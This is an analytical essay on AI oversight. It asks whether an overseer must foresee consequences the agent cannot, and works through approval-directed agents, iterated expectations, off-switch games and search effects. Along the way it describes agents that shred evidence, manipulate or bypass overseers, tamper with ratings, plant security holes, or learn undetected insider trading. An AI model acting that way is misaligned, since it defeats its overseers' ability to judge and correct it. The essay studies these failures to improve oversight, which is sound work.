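# Must an Overseer Foresee Consequences That the Overseen Agent Cannot Foresee?

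## The claim and the setting it comes from

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does, so that developers can use those judgments to train it, correct it or stop it. The overseer may be one person, a committee, or a person working with other AI programs. Much of this judging is forecasting, because the overseer usually has to decide whether to allow an action before seeing its results. Suppose an AI agent that helps run a power grid proposes sending more current through a transmission line on a hot afternoon, and an engineer has to rate the proposal before anything happens. The extra current would keep the city's air conditioning running if the line is sound, but it could burn out a line that is overdue for maintenance and cause a blackout. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety research plans,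 uses a similar burnt-out line as an example of an AI system doing harm without realising it.

The engineer may know nothing about the line's condition, and how much that matters depends on the agent. The agent may know nothing about it either, or it may have read a maintenance log that the engineer never opened and propose the action anyway, because keeping the current flowing has earned it good ratings before. For the ratings to keep such an agent safe, the engineer might have to foresee everything that could follow from the action, more than the agent foresees, or only as much. One line of argument in AI safety gives the least demanding answer, that the engineer need only know what the agent knows, because an agent cannot aim at a harm it does not foresee.

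### Agents, overseers and rewards

The agent is the AI system that its developers train or select to earn high ratings for its actions. The overseer gives those ratings, and may be a person, a group, or a process in which AI programs assist people.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent from ratings of its actions. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal settings to make the kinds of action that earned high reward more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the agent is good at getting reward. How well it does what its designers intended depends on how closely the reward matches what they wanted.

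The reward for a board game can be written in one line of code that gives one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Nobody can write such a line for a sound contract or a well-planned city, so the reward for those tasks has to come from human judgment in some form. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the task as creating agents that behave as their users intend, and proposed learning a reward function from the users' feedback. Chatbot developers do something similar. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning tunes the chatbot to score well with the second model. Part of the appeal, as Shah and colleagues explain, is that people can rate an answer faster and more cheaply than they can write one.

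Actions are harder to rate when their consequences are slow to appear. An overseer can let an action run, watch for an hour or a week, and reward the agent accordingly, but nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years for each result. When consequences are that far off, the overseer has to predict them and base the reward on a judgment of how good they would be. Approval is a rating of this kind, based on the results the overseer expects from the action.

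### Arthur and Hugh

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design in which an AI agent, Arthur, chooses its actions based entirely on the approval of a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate every action because Arthur predicts his ratings, which it might learn to do from a sample of real ones. Christiano called this behaviour approval-directed.

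Such an agent can be no better than the weaker of the two parties, because it takes an action only when the action looks good to both. Suppose that Arthur is playing chess and sees a queen sacrifice that wins by force in twelve moves. If Hugh would miss the point of the sacrifice even after long study, he would rate it as a blunder. Arthur predicts this and plays a duller move. Arthur also won't play a move that Hugh would admire if Arthur never considers it or can't tell that Hugh would admire it. Shah and colleagues illustrate the overseer's limits with AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players, by asking the reader to imagine a person trying to determine how good one of its moves is.

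Hugh would still want an assistant that can do no better than he can, mostly because Arthur is fast and cheap, while Hugh thinking at length is slow and expensive. If Arthur predicts Hugh's considered opinion well, Hugh gets something like several hours of his own deliberation on every small decision. Hugh can also raise the limit on Arthur's performance by handing the rating over to a stronger overseer, such as himself with a staff of AI assistants.

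How Hugh assigns his ratings also matters. Even if he knows more than Arthur, ratings that ignore the stakes can lead Arthur to make a reckless choice. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best available action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing then has a 99% chance of earning the 1, so Arthur crosses rather than taking a detour. Ratings that reflect the stakes fix this. If Hugh would give a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

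The more familiar way to direct a capable machine is to give it a goal and let it find the means. The machine then ranks actions by its own forecast of where they lead, and it can use all the foresight it has, including foresight its makers lack. This makes the approach attractive but also dangerous, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal pursues that goal with all its ability and has a motive to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. To be sure of the goal beforehand, someone would have to evaluate outcomes into the indefinite future. By contrast, distant consequences affect Arthur's choices only through Hugh's opinion of them. Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be comparatively mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a lackadaisical assistant, and Hugh will probably notice.

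The contrast is not entirely clean, because an agent that picks whatever action Hugh would rate highest still has a target, the rating. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly because he has misunderstood it. A thorough enough search will find those actions, and may also find proposals whose description alone manipulates Hugh when he reads it. Christiano acknowledged that an agent maximising approval might exploit errors in the ratings. Two proposed remedies were to make Arthur's internal reasoning steps approval-directed as well, and to keep Hugh smarter than the process that generates the options. But "smarter" leaves open how much Hugh has to know, and about what.

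### The claim

The claim is that an overseer's ratings give the agent no reason to choose an action it expects to be harmful, provided the overseer knows everything the agent knows that bears on how good the action is and rates it accordingly. This holds even if the overseer foresees nothing that the agent does not.

An overseer in that position has matching knowledge. jessicat (2016) made the same point in terms of estimates in *Informed oversight*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. If the overseer's rating is an efficient estimate of an action's value relative to the agent (roughly, the agent cannot predict any error in it), then from the agent's point of view, the action that gets the best rating is also the one that does the most good.

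The power grid example shows the informal reason. Suppose an agent favours blackouts. To cause one on purpose, it must choose an action that it expects to cause one, and it would expect this of overloading the line only if it had some inkling that the line is weak. By assumption, the engineer would then have that inkling too and would rate the proposal badly. Without the inkling, the agent sees the overload as just another way of moving current, and its liking for blackouts gives it no reason to prefer that line.

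Writers on intention build the same connection into their definitions. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) drew on criminal law to list conditions that any account of machine intent should meet. One is that an agent can intend a result of its actions only if it foresees that result, which excludes freak accidents. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, borrow an example from the philosophical literature. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not kill him intentionally, because he had no idea who the pedestrian was.

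However, an agent can foresee results that it does not aim at, and the claim has to cover those too. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car. Yet if an overseer's rating ignores the car, Bob is still free to burn it. To match the agent's knowledge, the overseer must therefore also know about the side effects the agent expects, meaning results that are not part of the action's aim. Similarly, Ashton notes that criminal law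 treats extremely likely side effects as "obliquely" intended, and gives the example of someone who bombs an aeroplane to collect insurance on it.

If the overseer had to foresee more than the agent, people could not oversee systems more capable than themselves, and the agent could not supply the missing knowledge because it would not have it either. If the overseer only has to know as much as the agent, the necessary knowledge already exists inside the agent and the task is to extract it, a problem called informed oversight. Christiano's hope for scaling up rested on matching being enough. People would start with a weak agent and a human overseer and then strengthen both together, so that the overseer matched the agent at every step and never had to be all-knowing.

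Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers scalable oversight, meaning methods that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. It cautions that the leading ideas might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI programs that would help with oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Developers have therefore yet to show that they can meet even the less demanding condition.

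In 2022, Christiano restated the requirement in terms of training. Developers sample some of the agent's decisions at random and evaluate them with the help of AI assistants. Suppose the evaluations are good enough that an action would predictably earn a low reward whenever the agent knows people would reject it on reflection. Then, as far as the agent can tell, the reward ranks actions by how good they are, and training favours an agent that tries to produce good ones. The evaluators don't need to catch a bad action that the agent itself believes is good. Christiano named two main ways this argument could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce an agent that earns high rewards only in order to pursue other aims once circumstances change. The claim is about the quality of the evaluations and does not address the second problem.

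One worry is that evaluators who can judge plans only a day ahead will face an agent that has just learned to plan years ahead. Christiano replied that the agent and the AI assisting the evaluators could learn from the same data, and could even be parts of a single model, so whatever helps one foresee more should help the other too. This seems right, but it assumes that the assistant uses everything the shared model has learned. Christiano's own research at the time concerned cases where the planning part has implicit knowledge about a plan that the supervising part doesn't use when it answers questions.

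### What counts as foreseeing

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. To rule it out, they say, it would be sufficient to know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and always to be correct in endorsing such outputs. The quotation marks around "knew" are theirs, and they are needed because an agent can foresee a consequence in at least three senses. This version of the claim is much easier to defend in some of those senses than in others.

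In the narrowest sense, foresight is a prediction that the agent uses in planning. A chess program that looks ahead through possible replies has it. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has it too. The agent has learned to want its changes accepted into a live program, and it adds a security hole because it expects the hole to let it release code without review later. In this sense of foresight, it is close to true by definition that an agent cannot aim at what it does not foresee.

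A consequence may also be available to the agent without having played any part in its choice. The agent would name it if asked, or would find it given more time. Shah and colleagues suggest that an overseer faced with a plan should ask the system to describe the plan's main side effects, and Ashton lets an agent intend things of which it is only "potentially aware". This reading has no natural stopping point. An agent that thinks for ten hours will find consequences that it missed in ten seconds, so what the overseer must match depends on how long the agent is allowed to think. The reading also leaves a loophole, because an agent may avoid examining the harms of its plans. Courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoid finding out about a crime as though they knew, a doctrine that Ashton discusses as wilful blindness. Training could produce a similar habit without deliberation,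 if plans whose harms the agent never examines tend to score better than plans whose harms it examines and reports.

Training can also build foresight into an agent's behaviour without the agent predicting anything. "Model-free" reinforcement learning does not explicitly plan more than a step ahead, but Ashton observes that it still plans implicitly, because the rewards the agent comes to expect carry signals about the desirability of later states. The agent then behaves as though it had looked ahead. Shah and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a stock-trading system earns reward for profit and loses reward when its overseers catch it trading on inside information. Training therefore reinforces the insider trading that overseers miss. The system might even come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. It need not predict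 any harm or deception, because training has already fitted its conduct to what its overseers fail to detect. An overseer who foresaw only what the system explicitly predicted would find nothing wrong.

To cover such cases, Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly. A system knows any factor behind its output that it could in principle predict, including factors it cannot put into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to detect them. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group "knows" in this sense that it does so. But a system that makes a joke about death to a user at a funeral does not know that the joke is in bad taste if nobody told it about the funeral, because that fact lies outside the system. Under this definition, the claim can cover the trading system, but it also demands more of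 the overseer, who must now match knowledge that the agent could not report even if it were perfectly candid, much as people cannot report their unconscious biases.

### What counts as safe

"Safely" is also ambiguous. The claim as stated is about safe incentives, meaning that the ratings give the agent no reason to choose an action it expects to be harmful. It doesn't cover whether the agent's expectations are accurate.

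People sometimes ask instead that the agent under oversight do no worse than the overseer acting alone. An overseer with no agent would also approve plans with bad consequences that nobody foresaw, but adding an agent can make such approvals more likely. Christiano argued that people who make sophisticated decisions for themselves generally understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. An agent may be such a search. An engineer working alone might weigh four ways of rerouting the current. An agent that sifts through a hundred thousand and submits the one that looks best to the engineer will sometimes submit the one the engineer is most mistaken about. To do no worse than the overseer alone, the arrangement needs some protection against that kind of selection, and the engineer's ordinary good sense, adequate for four options, may not provide it.

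The strongest demand is for safe outcomes, meaning that the actions taken do not in fact cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues explicitly say that knowing everything the system knows would not be enough to meet this demand. Their example is a system that designs a novel compound with destructive properties nobody expected, like Kurt Vonnegut's fictional ice-nine. They classify this as a mistake, and they rely on other protections against mistakes, such as testing and deployment in careful stages.

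Whether the grid engineer has to foresee more than the agent depends on what we mean by foresight and safety. If foresight means the predictions the agent used in planning, and safety means safe incentives, it is plausibly enough for the engineer to foresee as much as the agent does. If foresight also includes tendencies that training built into the agent, the engineer needs facts about the agent that the agent cannot supply. And if safety means that the city keeps its power, a weak line that neither of them knows about can cause an outage, however well the ratings work.

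## Why equal knowledge would be enough: the argument and its premises

The claim about safe incentives follows from a result in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. Suppose Bob knows everything Anne knows about a house, and perhaps more, and is about to give an honest estimate of its price. Anne's best guess at Bob's estimate is her own estimate. His extra information may push his estimate higher or lower, but if she could tell which, she would already have changed her own. Similarly, if an overseer knows at least as much as an agent, the agent's best prediction of the overseer's rating is its own estimate of how good the action is.

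### Twenty drilling sites

Suppose an agent must choose one of 20 sites for a town's new well, and an overseer rates the choice before drilling starts. One site is contaminated. A well at a clean site is worth +10 to the town, and a well at the contaminated site is worth −100.

Under shared ignorance, neither the overseer nor the agent knows which site is contaminated, so neither foresees the consequence. Each site has a 19 in 20 chance of being worth 10 and a 1 in 20 chance of being worth −100, so the overseer rates every site at the average, 4.5. The agent has no reason to prefer one site to another, and harm occurs one time in 20.

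If the overseer and the agent both know that site 7 is the contaminated one, the overseer rates it −100 and the others 10, so the agent avoids site 7.

Now suppose only the overseer knows. The agent can't tell which site will get the −100, so it expects a rating of 4.5 for each, which is what it thinks each site is worth. It may still propose site 7 by bad luck, but the overseer can then refuse.

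If only the agent knows about the contamination, it is a hidden consequence, one that the agent foresees and the overseer does not. Every site's rating stays at 4.5, including site 7's, so the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid or prefer that site. An agent that picked at random would do harm no more often than before. But the choice now depends on whatever else influences the agent. If it slightly prefers site 7 because the site is close to a road, the ratings will not offset that preference.

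The overseer can prevent this even if neither it nor the agent knows which site is contaminated. Suppose both have read a survey that clears ten of the sites, so the contaminated one must be among the other ten. A cleared site is worth 10 and a suspect one −1 on average. The overseer rates the sites at those values, so the agent picks a cleared site and avoids the harm.

### The derivation

Let V be the value of an action, which depends on facts that nobody may fully know. Write E[V | agent] for the agent's expectation of V given everything it knows, and E[V | overseer] for the overseer's. The overseer's rating is E[V | overseer]. The agent may not know what the rating will be, but it can work out what to expect. If the overseer's information includes the agent's, and both started from the same probabilities, then

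E[ E[V | overseer] | agent ] = E[V | agent].

The left side is the rating the agent expects, and the right side is the agent's own estimate of the action's value. They are equal because the overseer's extra information only divides the situations the agent considers possible into smaller groups. Within each group, the rating is the action's average value. The agent doesn't know which group it is in, so it averages the ratings, weighted by each group's probability, and gets the overall average. In the same way, averaging a school's class averages, weighted by class size, gives the school average.

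The equation holds for every action the agent might take, so the action with the highest expected rating is also the one the agent thinks is best. An agent that seeks approval will therefore do what it thinks is best.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London (2010) prove this law and its mirror image, and summarize both by saying that the coarser information "rubs out" the finer. The mirror image applies when the overseer knows less than the agent. The rating is then the overseer's less informed estimate, which the agent can predict exactly. That is why every site stayed at 4.5 when only the agent knew about site 7.

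The argument needs five premises:

1. Inclusion of information: the overseer knows everything the agent knows that bears on the value of the action.
2. Common prior: the two would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
3. Honest rating: the rating is the overseer's actual expectation of the action's value.
4. Rating-seeking: the agent chooses the action with the highest expected rating.
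5. No influence: the agent cannot change what the overseer knows, how the overseer judges, or how the rating is recorded.

### What fails without each premise

Without inclusion, the agent can foresee a harm that the ratings don't reflect, as it did at site 7. This can happen even when the overseer is more capable, because the agent may know things about its own action that the overseer never considered.

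Without a common prior, two people can have the same information and still disagree, and each will expect the other to be wrong in a particular direction. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) studied what one person, Anne, should expect another, Bob, to believe after seeing new evidence. If they share a prior, the law of iterated expectations implies that Anne expects Bob's updated estimate to equal their prior estimate, on average. If they don't, and each person's updated estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the evidence, then Anne expects Bob's updated estimate to be a weighted average of his prior estimate and hers. Her prior gets more weight as the evidence gets stronger.

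This can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the agent thinks action X is worth 2 and action Y is worth 5, while the overseer initially thinks X is worth 8 and Y is worth 3. The overseer then looks at some evidence before rating. If the evidence gets a quarter of the weight, the agent expects ratings of 6.5 for X and 3.5 for Y, so it proposes X, which it considers the worse action. If the evidence gets three quarters of the weight, the agent expects 3.5 for X and 4.5 for Y, so it proposes Y. Deferring to the overseer may do more good than insisting on Y if the overseer's initial estimates were better than the agent's. But the claim no longer holds, because the agent now has a reason to choose something it expects to be harmful.

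It isn't clear how often people and AI systems will share a prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models a person signalling preferences to a robot, assumes a commonly known prior but notes that real applications are unlikely to have one. Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether rational parties must share one. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, some people declare that beliefs should differ only when information does, and others find this unpersuasive. The post adds that decisions depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so the same decisions can fit many combinations of the two. An agent that thinks contamination is ten times less likely than the overseer does may therefore act just like one that minds contamination ten times less. An overseer who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to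 tell whether the agent disagrees about facts or has different values.

The argument fails if the overseer rates dishonestly or carelessly, even when knowledge is equal. Suppose the overseer's scale stops at −10, so a contaminated well gets −10 instead of −100. The agent can choose a site that is certain to be worth 5, or one that is worth 10 if clean but has a 10% chance of being contaminated. The risky site is really worth −1 on average, but it averages 8 on the shortened scale, so the agent picks it even though both parties know the risk. Christiano's bridge example has the same fault, since the ratings there did not reflect the stakes.

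If the agent doesn't seek high ratings, we can predict little about what it will do, even from perfect ratings. Small departures from rating-seeking matter less when the overseer is well informed. When both parties know about site 7, the agent gives up 110 points by choosing it, so a mild preference for being near a road won't change its choice. That preference is enough to determine the choice when only the agent knows, because it then gives up nothing by choosing site 7. The premise also covers only one action at a time. An agent that cared about its total rating over many years might accept a bad rating now to get a more lenient overseer later.

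The premise about influence helps keep the other premises true. Suppose the agent may drill at site 7 or not drill at all, and it has a survey showing that site 7 is contaminated. An overseer who reads the survey will rate drilling at −100 and doing nothing at 0. If the agent shreds the survey first and the overseer never learns that it existed, drilling gets a rating of 4.5. The agent gains nothing on average by hiding evidence that it hasn't seen, as long as the overseer knows that the evidence is missing. The overseer still knows everything the agent knows, so the equation still holds. The agent could also flatter or threaten the overseer, or tamper with the computer that stores the ratings. Even if nobody is trying to influence the overseer, a wide search through possible proposals can find ones that the overseer rates wrongly.

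The derivation also assumes that both parties draw every conclusion their information supports. Real reasoners don't, and two people with the same information can differ because one of them has done a calculation with it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a search for a version of the law that applies to reasoners with limited computing power. One of its examples is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Someone who hasn't calculated any of these twenty digits should guess 90, because a digit averages 4.5. After working out that the digit for 101 is 5, they should change the guess to 90.5, and should not expect calculating the rest to move it in either direction.

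ARC wanted an estimator that could never predict the direction of its own errors. It tried requiring the errors to average zero over a whole class of problems, but rejected that definition after running into obstacles on two test problems. An overseer who has all the agent's data but hasn't done the agent's calculations doesn't have equal knowledge, and how to state the principle correctly for such reasoners is still an open question.

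### Errors that the agent cannot predict

Nobody can write a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, even if the overseer spends much longer on each rating than the agent spends on the action. Christiano suggested that a weaker condition may be just as good. The reward need only capture our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". That is, when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which one we would prefer. (Higher rewards must also go with better outcomes, since a reward that was exactly upside down would pass this test.)

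The efficient estimate that jessicat called for is a similar idea. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site where jessicat's also appeared, explains that only the direction of the error has to be unpredictable. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but people shouldn't expect to predict that its guess will be 10% too high. If they had a way of spotting the error, the superintelligence could use it too and correct the guess. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

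The argument from efficiency takes one step. If the agent expects the error in each rating to be zero, the rating it expects equals the value it expects. Inclusion, a common prior and honesty are together one way to get such ratings, but the condition doesn't depend on how the overseer reached them. The ratings may be very inaccurate, provided the agent can't predict that they will be too high or too low on average.

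Efficiency is always relative to what someone knows. A share price that is efficient relative to the public may not be efficient relative to a director who has seen the unpublished accounts. A rating of 4.5 for every drilling site is right on average across the 20 sites and efficient relative to an agent that knows nothing about them, but not relative to an agent that knows about site 7. An overseer can therefore be well calibrated over thousands of ratings and still fail the condition on the one action about which the agent has inside knowledge.

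An overseer can also know less than the agent and still give useful ratings. Suppose only the agent knows that site 7 is contaminated, but the overseer runs a chemical test on whatever site the agent proposes, and the test is right four times out of five. If the test indicates contamination, the overseer's probability that the site is contaminated rises from 5% to about 17%, and the overseer gives a rating of −9.1. If it indicates clean ground, the rating is 8.6. Because the agent knows which site is contaminated, it expects a rating of about −5.6 for site 7 and about 5.0 for any other site, so it avoids site 7.

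But this protection is weak. Suppose the overseer can see that site 7 has better access, which makes a well there worth 12 points more whether or not it is contaminated. The agent now expects a rating of about 6.4 for site 7 and still 5.0 for the others, so it proposes the contaminated site, whose true value is −88. The test ranked the sites correctly only while they looked equally good. The test also fails Christiano's condition, because if the better access were worth about 10.6 points, the expected ratings would be equal even though the agent would know which site people would prefer.

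### An agent that can bypass the overseer

So far the agent has had to submit its action for a rating, but a capable agent might be able to act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to ask. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. The human knows how good the action would be for her.

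They proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the drilling example, a robot that doesn't know which site is contaminated gets an expected value of 4.5 if it drills at once and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits for a human who does know, she allows the drilling 19 times in 20 and stops it otherwise, which raises the expected value to 9.5.

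This depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her more erratic. If β is 10, she allows drilling at a clean site 73% of the time and at a contaminated one almost never, and waiting is worth 6.9 to the robot. If β is 100, she allows drilling at a clean site 52% of the time and at a contaminated one 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.6, less than the 4.5 the robot expects from drilling at once, so the robot does better to bypass her. Their example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

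### When each side knows something the other does not

In this game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In this version, the human and the AI agent each see only part of the situation. The agent may act, shut down or wait for the human's decision, and both receive the same payoff.

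Their Proposition 4.3 comes closest to formalizing the claim about matching knowledge. If the agent's observations add nothing to the human's, there is a best joint strategy in which the agent always waits for her decision. Neither of them has to see the whole situation. The human also doesn't have to know exactly what the agent saw, as long as it would tell her nothing more about the state of the world. If she has a clear map and the agent has a smudged copy, for example, she doesn't need to know where the smudges are. The agent can leave the decision to her because it could not correct any mistake she makes.

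Conversely, if the human's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is a best joint strategy in which the agent never waits. When the two know the same things, both results apply, so waiting and not waiting are equally good. An agent with the human's goals then loses nothing by submitting to her, but has no reason to do so. In the original off-switch game, the agent had a reason because the human might know something it didn't.

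When each side has information that the other lacks, always asking can be a mistake. Garber and colleagues show this with the File Deletion Game. The human wants to delete some files, and the agent writes code to do it. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the older version or the newer one, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

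| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. The agent and the human do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth +1 on average. When the agent asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. This strategy has an expected payoff of 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that it is optimal.

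Here the agent bypasses a perfectly rational human, and she is better off for it, because the agent can convey what it knows only by asking her or staying silent. If it could tell her which kind of code it had written, she would run only the code that suited her system, for an average payoff of 2, and the agent could leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it observed, there is again a best strategy in which it always waits.

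It would be natural to expect that giving the human part of the missing knowledge moves things part of the way. A variant of the game shows that it may not. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs:

| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

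If the human can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2, the best strategy is for the agent always to wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1. If she can see the full version number, the best strategy is for the agent to run type A code without asking and to wait only with type B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and allows on the others. The code then runs in every case except the one that loses 5, for an average of 4/3. Her extra information raises the payoff, but the agent defers to her less. If the agent still always waited, they would get only 7/6.

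Better communication can also make an agent defer less. In some games in the longer 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, adding one message to those the agent can send changes its behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. These examples prove only that such games exist, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar happens in practice. Still, the examples count against assuming that an overseer who knows nearly as much as the agent will get nearly as much deference as one who knows everything the agent knows.

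The human in these games also draws the right conclusions from the agent's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues considered a simpler human who ignores what that decision reveals. In some games, giving her more information makes both her and the agent worse off, so even an agent that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed. Doing so would violate the premise that the agent has no influence over what the overseer knows.

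All of these results assume a common payoff, so the agent wants exactly what the human wants. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff might not capture all of the human's preferences, so an agent that bypasses her to maximise it could still do something she objects to. They also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game is played only once.

The off-switch games leave out the main difficulty of oversight because, with a common payoff, the agent already cares about the value of its actions. It therefore has every reason to tell the human truthfully what it knows, and a wide enough channel of communication solves the problem. In the argument from iterated expectations, the agent cares only about its ratings, and the five premises imply that it will act as though it cared about the value of its actions. Such an agent will tell the overseer about site 7 if doing so raises its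 rating, but otherwise it has no reason to.

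## Consequences that neither the agent nor the overseer foresees

An agent cannot warn the overseer about a danger it has not noticed. When neither of them foresees a harm, the agent's incentives are still safe, but the outcome may be harmful, as when the agent drilled at the contaminated site one time in 20. How much this counts against the arrangement depends on what would have happened without it, since people also cause plenty of unforeseen harm on their own.

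### What the overseer would have done alone

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised this comparison with Christiano in an online discussion about designing rewards. He proposed that an overseer ask itself how much it would approve of a suggested action if the idea had been its own. The overseer would sometimes approve an action with bad consequences that it didn't foresee. But Wei Dai asked whether the same thing wouldn't happen if the overseer made the decisions itself.

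Christiano said that an overseer does not have to foresee consequences that the agent cannot foresee. He argued that people understand why their own sophisticated decisions work, unless they reached them by luck or a really powerful search. He added that such searches are frightening because people may not understand why the resulting decisions work.

Wei Dai seems to be right about any single action. If an engineer would approve a switching plan on the evidence in front of her, the plan is no more dangerous because a machine drafted it. Christiano's reply is about how plans reach her. A locksmith who cuts a key from the measurements of a lock knows why it turns, but someone who tries ten thousand random keys until one turns knows only that it turned, and that key may have bent a pin in the lock.

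Still, Christiano overestimates how well people understand their own decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. People can also understand why a decision achieves its purpose without understanding its side effects. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 had good reasons for choosing them, because the gases don't burn and hardly react with anything. That stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone, and nobody pointed this out until 1974.

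Christiano granted later in the discussion that people often expect an action to go well because similar ones have gone well before, and that an overseer can't leave out this reasoning. Wei Dai replied that someone deciding alone then runs the same risk. Suppose such a person had an imperfect detector of network attacks and tried various ways of protecting their network. If one of them made the detector wrongly report no attack, they would think it had worked and use it much more.

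Only the exception Christiano made for powerful searches still holds from his reply. A person might try a dozen defences, while an AI agent might try a million. So the fair comparison is between an overseer working alone, slowly and with the few options a person has, and an overseer approving what an agent finds.

### Why the same ignorance can cost more

Suppose one approved action in 10,000 causes a serious harm that nobody foresaw, whether an engineer or an agent proposes it. An engineer who takes five such actions a day, 250 days a year, causes a harm about once every eight years. An agent that takes 1,000 a day causes one every ten days. The harm per action is the same, and the agent also does far more useful work, but people cannot learn from the harms any faster. If a harm takes a month to come to light, the agent will have taken another 30,000 actions by then and caused about three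 more harms.

Human review doesn't speed up when agents work faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a world where AI agents' work can grow without limit but human oversight can't, so the share of the work that people can verify shrinks towards zero. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and better tools for reviewers could slow the decline. Even so, an overseer who checks every action of a human colleague may be able to check only a sample of an agent's actions.

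Copies of one agent also make the same mistakes at the same time. If 1,000 engineers each have a 1% chance of overlooking some fault, and they err independently, about ten of them will overlook it. If 1,000 copies of an agent have the same 1% chance but always err together, usually none will overlook it, but one time in a hundred they all will. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but a power company can probably repair ten failed substations in a week and perhaps not a thousand.

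The figure of one in 10,000 may be too low for an agent. Engineers mostly do things that other engineers have done many times, and they have stopped doing the things that went badly. When an agent chooses an unfamiliar option, there is no such record to draw on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects the risk to one of the main attractions of agents, their ability to work with less instruction and choose more freely how to operate. This flexibility makes agents more likely to take unforeseen actions that affect critical systems, and makes it harder for an overseer to know what to look at. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI systems make "alien mistakes", unlike those people make on the same task, so reviewers whose instincts come from checking human work may miss them.

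### How a search picks out the overseer's mistakes

Suppose an overseer rates 1,000 equally good actions. Each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, so about two thirds of the ratings fall within one point of the truth. The agent submits the action with the highest rating, which has the largest positive error because the actions are equally good. That rating is too high by about 3.2 points on average, even though no one meant to deceive anyone. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

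In this example, the curse causes only disappointment, because every action is equally good. If the actions differ in value, searching through more of them helps. Suppose their true values also follow a standard normal distribution. The top rating among 1,000 actions then averages about 4.6, and the action with that rating is worth about 2.3 on average. That is half its rating, but much better than an action picked at random, which is worth zero on average.

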